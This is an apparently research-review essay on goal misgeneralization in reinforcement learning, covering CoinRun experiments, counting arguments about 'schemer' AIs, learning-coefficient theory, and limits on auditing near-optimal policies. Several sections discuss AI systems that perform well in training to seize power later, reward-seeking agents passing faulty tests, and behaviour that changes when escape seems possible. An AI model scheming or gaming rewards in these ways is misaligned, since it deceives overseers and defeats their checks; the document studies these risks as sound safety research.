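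In these examples, pursuing the unintended goal got a perfect score in training. An agent can also learn an unintended goal that scores only nearly as well as the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a game in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster hits it. Shields protect the agent but earn no points. One agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In 200-step games, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, after which shields were useless. The agent trained on 25-step games kept collecting them anyway, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games.

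The short games contained evidence about the right goal, since the agent sometimes ate an apple and was never rewarded for a shield. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have scored well, so that goal belongs to a Rashomon set rather than a version space. The agent's behaviour also fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present, so a list of just these two goals would not have described it. Training on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, almost completely removed the problem.

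### What a hundred training runs can miss

Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across multiple random seeds, though they don't say how many. Unlike McCoy's copies of BERT, which varied widely, the retrained agents kept learning the same unintended goal. In CoinRun, the goal of collecting the coin fits the training reward perfectly, because the agent is rewarded for doing exactly that. Agreement between runs is therefore no evidence that the data allow only one goal, and a developer who listed only the goals found by retraining might have left out collecting the coin.

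Simple arithmetic shows how much a sample can reveal. If a training procedure produces a certain goal in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is

(1 − p)^n.

If a goal appears in 3% of runs, the chance that 100 runs all miss it is 0.97^100, or about 5%. A goal that appears in none of 100 runs therefore probably has a frequency below 3% under that procedure. With five runs the limit is 45%, and with one run it is 95%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs.

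This limit applies only to how often one training procedure produces a goal. A goal could fit the reward perfectly, earning the maximum score in every training level, and still never appear because the network learns some other goal more easily. A different network, learning rate or order of tasks might then produce it regularly. For the COMPAS data, where a complete list of near-optimal trees exists, sampling found fewer than one in a thousand of them. Nobody has such a list for CoinRun agents, so nobody can calculate what share retraining finds. More runs of the same kind will mostly find the same common goals, so researchers have also varied the training itself.

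### How training history changes an agent's preferences

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. The goals came in three colours and four shapes. Some agents had a single goal, such as a red cross, while others learned one goal and then trained on a second. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

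The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 24 objects, which make 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 games with each pair. One colour and two of the shapes had never been training goals. In training, the agents had never been rewarded for choosing, say, a blue cross over a red ring, or the reverse.

The choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, so that the agent's probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. They calculated the scores from three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they predicted the preferred object correctly 89.73% of the time. An agent with no stable preferences, or one that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, would not be predictable in this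 way.

That figure shows that an agent's choices predict its other choices, but not that anyone could have predicted them from the training. For this harder task, Brown and Young built a simple model that gives each colour and shape a value and adds the two to get an object's value. Training on a goal raises the values of its two features until their sum reaches a target.

Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, all values start at zero and the target is 2. After training on a red cross, "red" and "cross" are each worth 1. If the agent next trains on a red ring, that object is already worth 1 because of its colour, so "red" and "ring" share the remaining 1 equally.

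| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second agent would usually choose a blue cross over a blue ring, although it was most recently trained to find rings. The table also shows why order matters when two goals share a feature. If the agent had instead trained on a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features would be worth 1 in either order.

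The real agents behaved much like this. Those trained on two goals in turn kept some preference for the features of the first. When both goals had the same colour, that colour became more valuable, and the agents learned less about the new shape. Reversing the order of the goals had strong effects only when they shared a feature.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects, while one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, mattered least. But Langosco's agent followed colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line, so the preference seems to depend on the particular shapes and colours.

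The full model allows for these differences with 57 parameters, whose values are the same for all 298 agents. The table shows how often the full model and two simpler versions predicted the preferred object. The last column leaves out games in which the agent reached neither object, so it measures only how well each model predicts the preference between the two.

| Information used | All outcomes | Preference between the two objects |
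|---|---|---|
| Full training history | 87.71% | 79.03% |
| Both stages, but not their order | 87.10% | 78.58% |
| Last stage only | 77.28% | 71.69% |

The model had already been fitted to these agents, but its errors were only slightly larger when Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories. Overall, what an agent had learned earlier mattered a good deal, and the order mattered much less.

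Each of the 298 agents had a different training history, and each history was run with only one seed. The study can therefore show patterns across many histories, but not how much two agents with the same history would differ. If one agent prefers crosses and another, trained in the reverse order, prefers rings, chance could explain part of the difference. Brown and Young argue that having many similar histories partly makes up for the single seeds. That is reasonable for the averages, but similar histories don't show which other goals a particular history could have produced.

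### Rare levels that separate two goals

Two goals can earn different training rewards only in levels where they lead to different behaviour. If such levels are rare, an agent with the wrong goal loses very little reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when this becomes a problem.

In their main example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training can stop within 0.02 of the best possible average, this mouse counts as fully trained. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of levels after release, and the mouse scores 0 instead of 1 in those levels, its average loss rises to 0.9.

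The first theorem generalizes the example. Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals, and let ε be the shortfall tolerated in training. If α is no larger than ε, some policy within that tolerance pursues the wrong goal perfectly in every level. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, so finding out whether training produces one requires experiments.

The second theorem covers training that minimizes the highest regret in any level instead of maximizing the average score. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible score minus the score it gets. In the theorem's setting the agent sees the whole level, so a perfect policy would have no regret anywhere. A policy within ε of this ideal therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, however rare. With ε = 0.02, this rules out a mouse that gets 0 instead of 1 in even a single level. Defining near-optimal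 policies by the worst case instead of the average thus makes the set of them smaller.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three games, with α between 0.001% and 10%. The standard method, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution, produced agents with the wrong goal in the game with cheese in the corner until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only about 1% in a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish. Langosco and colleagues had found that randomizing the coin's position in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced the problem. The percentage needed differs between games, so it has to be measured for each one.

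The researchers approximated the second objective with programs that search for levels with high regret and train the agent on those more often. In the corner game, every version of this method produced the right goal when 1% of levels separated the goals. The most advanced version also made small random changes to difficult levels and was given the best possible score for each one. It worked in all three games at every positive α tested, down to one level in 100,000.

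Usually a program has to estimate the best possible score, and the estimate can be wrong. In the game with keys and chests, one version used the highest score the agent had achieved in a level. Agents seldom did well by chance in the levels that mattered, so the program underestimated regret in those levels and didn't select them often enough. The result was worse than with random levels.

The method also needs a way to produce levels that separate the goals. When training included no such levels, selecting and repeating levels couldn't help, but a version that could move the cheese away from the corner prevented the wrong goal. The reward must also be correct in those unusual levels, which the developers may never have thought about, like the lava in the earlier example.

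### Learning several reward functions on purpose

Another approach is to search for several goals instead of waiting for different seeds to produce them. Some methods for image classifiers train one network with several output layers and penalize agreement between the layers on unlabeled data. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to an agent in *CoinRun*.

Their program first learned from levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and used the images it collected to form two hypotheses about the reward. One was that the reward was for reaching the end of the level, and the other was that it was for getting the coin. The researchers could train an agent on the average of the two reward functions, or show a person an image of success under each hypothesis and ask which was right.

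| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two reward hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Reward hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident. Standard training added less than 4 percentage points to that rate, probably because the agent had learned to avoid monsters and holes. A single answer from a person added about 16 points. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the new agent turned back for the coin.

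The person's answer serves the same purpose as a label in query by committee, because it is about a case on which the candidates disagree. But the program could form its two hypotheses only because it had already seen levels where the coin was not at the end. The algorithm is also proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues don't report how many seeds they used, so it is hard to judge how reliably it would find both hypotheses again.

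Two hypotheses may also be too few. Langosco's experiment with a permeable wall distinguished the goal of moving right from the goal of reaching the wall, but Armstrong's test would count both as reaching the end of the level. A person can reject a wrong goal only if the program outputs an alternative, and neither retraining nor this method guarantees that it will output every alternative.

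## Arguments from the number of goals that fit the training reward

Many goals can fit an agent's training reward, and the developers would usually accept only a few of them. Concluding that the agent probably has one of the others assumes that training is about equally likely to produce each fitting goal. Langosco's retrained CoinRun agents kept learning the same unintended goal, which suggests that training is more likely to produce some fitting goals than others.

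### Three families of motives

Nobody can list every goal that fits the training of a modern AI system, but the goals can be sorted into kinds, as Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris did in December 2025 with their behavioral selection model. They treat an AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions. Training strengthens a pattern when the actions it promotes earn reward. Some patterns are motives, which promote whatever actions the AI expects to bring about a certain result. To predict which motives will survive training, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph of causes and effects and locate each motive's result on it.

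One example is an agent that writes code. Its actions affect how many tests the code passes and how highly a separate AI program rates the work, and the reward is the sum of these two numbers. The reward determines how much influence a pattern keeps once the company deploys the agent. That influence could bring the agent long-term power, which is useful for almost any purpose. In the graph of these causes and effects, three families of motives can earn the maximum reward.

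| What the agent seeks | Why it scores well in training | What it would probably do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, or influence after training | Training selects for exactly this | Go on doing whatever training would reward |
| Something that influence makes possible, such as making paperclips for centuries | It has to get through training before it can gain the power it needs | Try to gain power |
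| A mixture of narrower things, such as passing tests and pleasing users | With the right weights, the drives add up to high-scoring behaviour | Depends on the drives |

The motive the developers intended may not be among the goals that fit the training reward. If one of the tests is faulty, an agent that only wants working code will fail it, while an agent that wants reward will write whatever passes.

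All three families can earn the same reward, so reward alone doesn't determine which one training produces. Mallen and Shlegeris conclude that the outcome depends on priors, meaning everything apart from reward that makes one motive more likely than another. An AI that first learned to imitate human writing may keep some humanlike motives. Training may also favour motives that take fewer parameters to encode or require less reasoning before each action. Priors can outweigh reward. Many current models probably finish training without learning some forms of cheating that would have scored higher, because they never happened to try them. A list of plausible motives should therefore include some that score below the maximum, as a Rashomon set does with models.

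Developers can sometimes distinguish motives that earn the same reward. For example, they could truthfully offer an agent a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that seeks reward will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it. An agent that seeks influence after training will refuse, and one that seeks long-term power probably will too.

Oliver Habryka objected that the model leaves out reflection, though a capable AI might think about its own motives and revise them. In a 2026 clarification, Mallen agreed that this was the most important omission and that reflection might be the main cause of an AI's motives. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than natural selection, and Mallen expects something similar in AIs once they are stable enough to build on their own earlier thinking. In that case, even a complete list of the goals that fit the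 training reward might not include the goal an AI ends up with.

### Counting schemers

Mallen and Shlegeris mention the number of possible goals as one source of a prior. Carlsmith (2023) examines that argument in detail in *Scheming AIs*, where a "schemer" is an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

Suppose developers reward an agent for collecting gold coins within an episode (one run of the task). An agent that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It might want the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, from making paperclips to spreading happiness, because each would give it a reason to score well now. So more of the goals that lead to high scores belong to schemers than to non-schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to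 produce a schemer.

Whether those extra goals fit the training reward depends on what the agent knows. Under the stricter definition earlier, a goal fits only if every policy optimal for it scores well. In the training room with one red cross, "make paperclips" doesn't fit, because nothing the agent does there affects paperclips. It fits only for an agent that knows it is in training and expects a high score to help it make paperclips afterwards. Agents trained on CoinRun lack this knowledge, so their behaviour is weak evidence for or against scheming.

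Carlsmith relies on a "hazy" version of the argument. He argues that there are many ways to be a schemer and still score well, so without a good reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He does not accept the strict version, which treats every high-scoring model as equally likely, because training may favour or disfavour schemers as a class. Suppose a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we want to guess where Bob ate. If Bob has no preference, he probably ate at a Chinese restaurant. If he may prefer one cuisine, the ratio matters much less. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed AI that understands its situation and learned by standard methods.

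Even an enormous ratio of schemers to non-schemers might not matter much. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that most improves performance. If each step can at least halve the range of possible goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome the ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. But if both kinds of agent perform identically, nothing in training favours non-schemers, and more steps give no more reason to expect one. Carlsmith thinks their performance may differ, because a schemer has to use some of its reasoning on its plan.

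The number of goals might also matter because training modifies the goal an agent already has, and with so many scheming goals available, one of them may be close to it. Suppose an agent has come to want round gold objects, some of which are not coins. Training could improve its score by narrowing the goal to coins, or by turning the agent into a schemer that wants round gold objects for all time. But gradient descent can only reach the scheming goal through small changes that each improve the score, and caring about gold for slightly longer may not improve it at all. Carlsmith regards this objection as serious but not decisive.

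### The same argument predicts that networks can't generalize

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies that the same reasoning would also lead to a false conclusion about generalization. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, so by counting alone, a neural network should almost always memorize its examples and learn nothing general.

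Their example is a network trained on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that get all 992 training problems right is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. If each function were equally likely, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any new problem right. Real networks trained on these problems do generalize. The calculation describes Mitchell's learner without a bias, which has no basis for predicting new labels because it can fit any labels.

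Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. An inability to represent such functions therefore can't explain why networks generalize. When the researchers rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples, they got networks with nearly perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on new data. Some had weights close to those of a normally trained network with 98.5% test accuracy, so ordinary training had avoided bad solutions that were nearby.

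Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their example convincingly refutes the strict argument, at least when that argument counts functions, but it gives much less support to so low a figure. Carlsmith replied with another story about Bob, in which his town has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and we learn that he played golf last week. Counting venues would have wrongly predicted that he went to the cinema, but that tells us little about where he eats. To show that schemers are unlikely, one would need to identify the bias that makes networks generalize and then show that it also works against scheming. If the bias is towards simplicity, it might favour schemers, whose goals can be very simple.

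Belrose and Pope offer some evidence of this kind. Neural networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, but a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. They promised to discuss this more fully later.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal over and above its patterns of behaviour. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots will catch the same flies in a pond where nearly all such dots are flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of evolution, because natural selection couldn't determine whether the frog was aiming at flies or at black dots. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise fact to determine, and that selection only has to produce the right behaviour in situations the frog is likely to meet. That answer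 is reasonable for frogs, but it is less reassuring for an AI that may face situations its developers didn't expect.

### Why a count needs a weighting

The number of goals also depends on how one describes them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a random chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle depends on how the chord is randomly chosen.

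If we choose the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4. Each method treats all its options as equally likely, but "a random chord" has no definite meaning until we specify how to choose it.

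The same thing happens with the eight goals that fit training in the room with one red cross. In the room with a blue cross and a red ring, only the goal "red" sends the agent to the ring, so counting goals gives a probability of 1/8. But the eight goals produce only four kinds of response: go to the cross, go to the ring, treat them as equally good, or have no target. Counting responses gives 1/4, and neither calculation uses any information about how training works.

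In the discussion of the 2026 post, one reader answered that the choice of description hardly matters, because goals that are good for people would be a tiny share of the total under almost any description. The reply was that very few of the DNA sequences that could build something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. An outcome that has a small share under every natural-looking count need not be improbable if the selection process favours it.

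Evan Hubinger, another researcher who has argued that schemers are likely, replied to Belrose and Pope that they should have counted programs instead of functions. Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long and the computer ignores any bits the program doesn't need. A general rule for addition might need 100 bits, which leaves 900 free, so 2^900 programs implement it. A program that memorizes might need 300 bits to store the training answers and another 500 to specify arbitrary answers to new problems. There are 2^500 ways to choose those arbitrary answers, and each leaves 200 bits free, which makes 2^700 programs. Programs that implement the general rule therefore outnumber programs that memorize by 2^200 to 1, so counting programs can correctly predict that learners generalize.

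To apply this method to goals, suppose (with invented figures) that the machinery for scheming takes 150 bits, after which any string of bits will serve as the goal. Then there are 2^850 schemers. If specifying the intended goal takes 120 bits, 2^880 programs have that goal, so they outnumber the schemers. Surprisingly, the number of different goals a schemer could have does not affect the comparison, because every extra bit in the description of a goal doubles the number of goals and halves the number of programs for each. All that matters is whether it takes more bits to specify the right goal or to build a schemer. Carlsmith also considers the time that a schemer spends on extra reasoning, and guesses that this matters more than any saving from a simpler goal.

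Belrose and Pope see no reason why results about abstract programs should carry over to neural networks. Hubinger agreed that one could count settings of a network's parameters instead, but thought nobody understood them well enough to do it.

### Parameter volume and the learning coefficient

The natural way to weight the functions a neural network can compute is by the volume of parameter space that produces each one. If training picked weights at random from those that fit the data, functions computed by more settings of the weights would come up more often. Settings that compute the same function should therefore be counted separately, unlike the duplicate trees that distorted the averages over a Rashomon set.

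Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how this volume behaves near a minimum of the loss. The volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^λ

as ε gets smaller. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Take a network with a single weight w and a loss of w². The loss is at most ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If d weights all affect the loss in this way, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), and λ is d/2. Weights that have no effect on the loss add nothing to λ. A low coefficient therefore means that the function puts few constraints on the weights, and in this sense the function is simple.

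Small differences in λ change the volume enormously. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, at ε = 0.01 a solution with λ = 2 has a volume of about 10^−4, and one with λ = 5 has a volume of about 10^−10. The simpler solution's volume is therefore a million times larger. At ε = 0.0001, it is a trillion times larger.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the theory to agents that learn from reward. They study an idealized learner that gives every setting of the weights a probability, and reduces it exponentially as the estimated regret (here an average over all games) rises. After n recorded attempts at the task, the learner prefers the region of parameter space with the lowest value of

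nG + λ log n,

where G is the regret of the policy in that region. The formula leaves out smaller terms. The proof requires that no possible attempt can beat the best expected score from the same starting position, which holds, for example, if actions have certain results and the network can represent an optimal policy.

Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.05 and a λ of 10, while an optimal policy has no regret and a λ of 30. After 1,000 attempts the simple policy scores 50 + 69 = 119 and the optimal one scores 207, so the learner selects the simple one. After 10,000 attempts the scores are 592 and 276, so it selects the optimal one. The switch comes at about 3,200 attempts. If the simple policy's regret were only 0.01, perhaps because it fails only in rare levels, the switch would come at about 19,800.

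If both policies have zero regret, the switch never happens. Only the λ log n terms remain, so more data of the same kind make the learner favour the simpler policy more strongly. The number of goals that fit the training reward therefore matters very little for this idealized learner, because almost all the probability goes to those with the lowest learning coefficient, whether or not the developers intended them.

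Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a simplified version of the mouse-and-cheese game, with 11 × 11 open squares. In their main setting, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of games and in a random place in the other 60%. They estimated the learning coefficient during 25 training runs with different seeds.

| Stage of training | What the mouse does | Average learning coefficient |
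|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

The policy stayed nearly the same for long periods and then changed quickly. At each change, regret fell and the learning coefficient rose, as the theory predicts. A developer who stopped training during the second stage would have had a mouse that went to the corner, even though the reward was for reaching the cheese, which was somewhere else in most games.

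The mouse skipped the second stage in some other settings, where it lost less by taking longer to reach the cheese. The coefficient also fell gradually late in the third stage while the behaviour hardly changed, so the same policy can have different coefficients depending on how the network implements it. A goal's total volume would include all of these implementations. The experiment also compares policies that earn different scores, whereas the hardest cases for a developer are goals that earn the same score.

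### Does gradient descent follow volume?

All of this applies to an idealized learner, and Elliott and colleagues say that exactly how it relates to gradient descent is an open problem. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think that real training probably does not sample weights in proportion to their probability under such a learner. They find a weaker claim more plausible, namely that the network's design makes simple functions abundant and gradient descent only has to sample low-loss weights without much bias.

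One obstacle to these arguments is that gradient descent moves in small steps, so it may never reach a region with a large volume. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, compare the later stages of gradient descent to a fluid spreading through porous rock. They conclude that, with reasonable training settings, the weights settle locally into roughly the idealized learner's distribution, adjusted for which regions gradient descent can reach. This supports a role for volume near where training ends up, but not over the whole space of possible goals.

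Direct tests have disagreed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) recounts that Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly, and found that such networks did worse on new data than trained ones. Yang and colleagues estimated volumes with a method from molecular physics and found that typical low-loss networks often did at least as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, because guessing weights takes far too long with more, while Yang and colleagues used large datasets.

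Pakman and colleagues looked at sizes in between, using small image classifiers in which every weight is either +1 or −1. The number of possible networks is therefore finite, though even the smallest design has about 76,000 weights. They estimated how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy with a program that flipped a few weights at a time and steered away from combinations it had already visited often. Some of these runs took more than three weeks. The table shows the results for the basic design. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors. The trained networks come from gradient descent that used all the training examples at every step. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies.

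| Images | Training examples | Random | Trained | Errors of random network ÷ errors of trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

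Volume clearly explains much of the networks' accuracy. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, while a typical random network that fits 600 examples is right on 75% of new digits. But across all the designs and training methods, gradient descent beat such random networks by 17 to 30 percentage points with 30 examples and by 5 to 14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that this advantage generally shrinks as data increase, which would reconcile the earlier tests. Measured by the ratio of errors, it also shrank for clothing but grew for digits, because the trained networks' errors on digits fell even faster than the random networks' errors. The advantage would have to keep shrinking well beyond 600 examples, and do so for ordinary weights, before volume alone could predict what training produces.

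Even a perfect match in accuracy would not settle the question about goals, because the test images came from the same source as the training images. Two procedures could produce equally accurate agents but differ in how often those agents pursue the coin or the end of the level. A more direct test would estimate the volume of parameter space that corresponds to each goal and compare it with how often retraining produces that goal.

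## How many tests it takes to tell near-optimal policies apart

Suppose a developer has a list of all the policies an agent might have learned. The policies score about equally well in training, and the developer wants to run tests to find out which one the agent has. In the earlier example with coloured crosses and rings, three test rooms were enough to identify any of eight goals, because each room halved the number of remaining goals. If every test halves the list, identifying one of M policies takes log₂ M tests, or 10 tests for 1,024 policies.

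Testing can be much slower if each test can expose only b of the policies and all the others respond alike. The developer then needs about M/b tests. With b = 1, that is nearly one test per policy on the list, the same difficulty active learners faced with Dasgupta's slices on a circle. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) gives conditions under which testing an agent is this slow.

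### Measuring how much near-optimal policies differ

Shihab and colleagues compare policies by their occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t).

The discount factor is γ, t starts at 0, and the factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, and an agent starts in the left room, goes right, and then stays there forever. The entry for "left room, go right" is 0.1, and the entry for "right room, stay" is 0.9. The policy's score is the sum of each entry times its reward.

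The distance between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, known as the total variation distance. It is 0 if their occupancy measures are identical and 1 if they never take the same action in the same state. Let H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. Shihab and colleagues ask how many balls of radius 1/H it takes to cover the occupancy measures of all the near-optimal policies. The base-2 logarithm of that number is the occupancy Rashomon capacity, so a set that needs 1,024 balls has a capacity of 10 bits. (Hsu and Calmon's Rashomon capacity is a different quantity, which measures how much the scores for one person vary.)

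### When each query exposes only a few policies

In the main theorem, an auditor picks any state and learns the exact probability of each action the agent might take there. The policies on the list have *b-sparse signatures* if, in every state, all but at most b of them give the same "background" response. If the M policies are equally likely, an auditor who makes n queries identifies the right one with probability at most

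(nb + 1)/M.

The proof is short. Each query can draw an unusual response from at most b policies, so n queries can expose at most nb of them. The agent's policy is one of these with probability at most nb/M, and we can assume that the auditor then always identifies it. Otherwise every response is the background one, and at least M − nb policies would have given exactly the same responses. The auditor has to guess among them, and is right with probability at most 1/(M − nb). The total is

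nb/M + ((M − nb)/M) × 1/(M − nb) = (nb + 1)/M.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because a run of background responses only lets the auditor rule out policies.

Shihab and colleagues construct an environment where this happens. The agent starts at a junction that sends it at random into one of M long corridors, and every step earns the same reward whatever the agent does. Policy 1 takes an unusual action throughout corridor 1 and behaves normally elsewhere, policy 2 does the same in corridor 2, and so on. All M policies are optimal, and a query about a corridor can expose only one of them. With 1,024 corridors, a 90% chance of success requires (n + 1)/1,024 to be at least 0.9, so the auditor needs 921 queries. Ten queries would be enough if each one halved the set of candidates, but here they give a success rate of about 1%.

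A large number of optimal policies does not by itself make testing slow. Suppose an agent has to cross an 8×8 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right by a shortest path. It makes seven moves right and seven down, in any order, so there are 3,432 optimal paths. Half of them begin by going right and half by going down, so an auditor who asks which way the agent moves first eliminates 1,716. By asking the same question at each square the agent would reach next, the auditor can learn the whole path in fourteen queries.

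| Environment | Optimal policies on the list | Queries with perfect halving | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 corridors | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| 128 corridors | 128 | 7 | 115 |
| 1,024 corridors | 1,024 | 10 | 921 |
| 4×4 grid | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| 6×6 grid | 252 | 8 | 10 |
| 8×8 grid | 3,432 | 12 | 14 |

The corridor figures are for a 90% chance of success, while the grid figures are for certainty.

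Shihab and colleagues also show that an auditor with a suitable list of policies, and a set of states where their responses differ, can identify the policy by querying every state in the set. They conclude that the difficulty lies in drawing up the list. The corridor example suggests otherwise, because the auditor has the complete list from the start and still needs almost one query per corridor.

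### When the auditor sees one action at a time

Auditors often see only which action an agent takes, so they have to estimate each action's probability from repeated trials. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability in each of 1,024 states, except that there may be one state where it chooses the first action 52% of the time. The auditor wants to know whether such a state exists.

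The information in one sample from the odd state is proportional to the square of the shift in probability, here 0.02. The auditor doesn't know where to look, so on average only one sample in 1,024 comes from that state. The number of samples must therefore be at least of the order of

1,024/0.02² = 2,560,000.

This figure leaves out a constant factor. Doubling the shift would divide the number of samples needed to detect it by four.

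### Staying close to a trusted policy

A developer can avoid the search by training the agent so that fewer policies remain to distinguish. Shihab and colleagues propose subtracting from the score a penalty equal to λ times the total variation distance from a trusted reference policy. They assume that the reference policy is optimal. No other policy can then score higher, and the reference policy's own penalty is zero, so any policy whose penalized score is within α of the best must be within α/λ of the reference. If λ is at least αH, all these policies fit in a single ball of radius 1/H, and the capacity is zero.

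The method was checked on the 252 shortest paths across a 6×6 grid, with α = 0.01 and a reference path that goes right five times and then down five times. A penalty weight of 0.02 left 16 paths, 0.05 left two, and 0.10 left only the reference path. The example also shows that the method requires the developer to already have a trustworthy optimal policy, which the developer could simply have used.

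A penalty of this kind is more useful when the trusted policy is safe but mediocre. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested penalties on the difference between occupancy measures in simulations where the training reward is an imperfect substitute for what the designer wants. Its main penalty uses the chi-squared divergence instead of the total variation distance, and rises steeply when the agent often does things that the trusted policy rarely does. In one simulation, a few self-driving cars are supposed to shorten everyone's journey, but the training reward is for average speed. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the on-ramps to speed up highway traffic. The table shows the true reward, which is negative in every case, so numbers closer to zero are better.

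| | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Insulin doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 |
| Training without a penalty | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 |
| Training with the chi-squared occupancy penalty | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 |
| Training on the true reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 |

With the penalty, the agent did better than the trusted policy in all three simulations. It achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and insulin dosing, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation, where good policies are presumably further from the trusted one. These results are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a developer who can't measure the true reward couldn't identify.

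Penalising differences between actions, the usual method for language models, did not help with insulin dosing. Each slightly smaller dose looks harmless, but together they lead to blood sugar levels far outside the healthy range. An occupancy penalty also counts the resulting states, but nobody can calculate it exactly in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) argue in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that this penalty gives only a weak worst-case guarantee. They instead train the agent to do as well as possible under the least favourable true reward that has a given correlation with the training reward.

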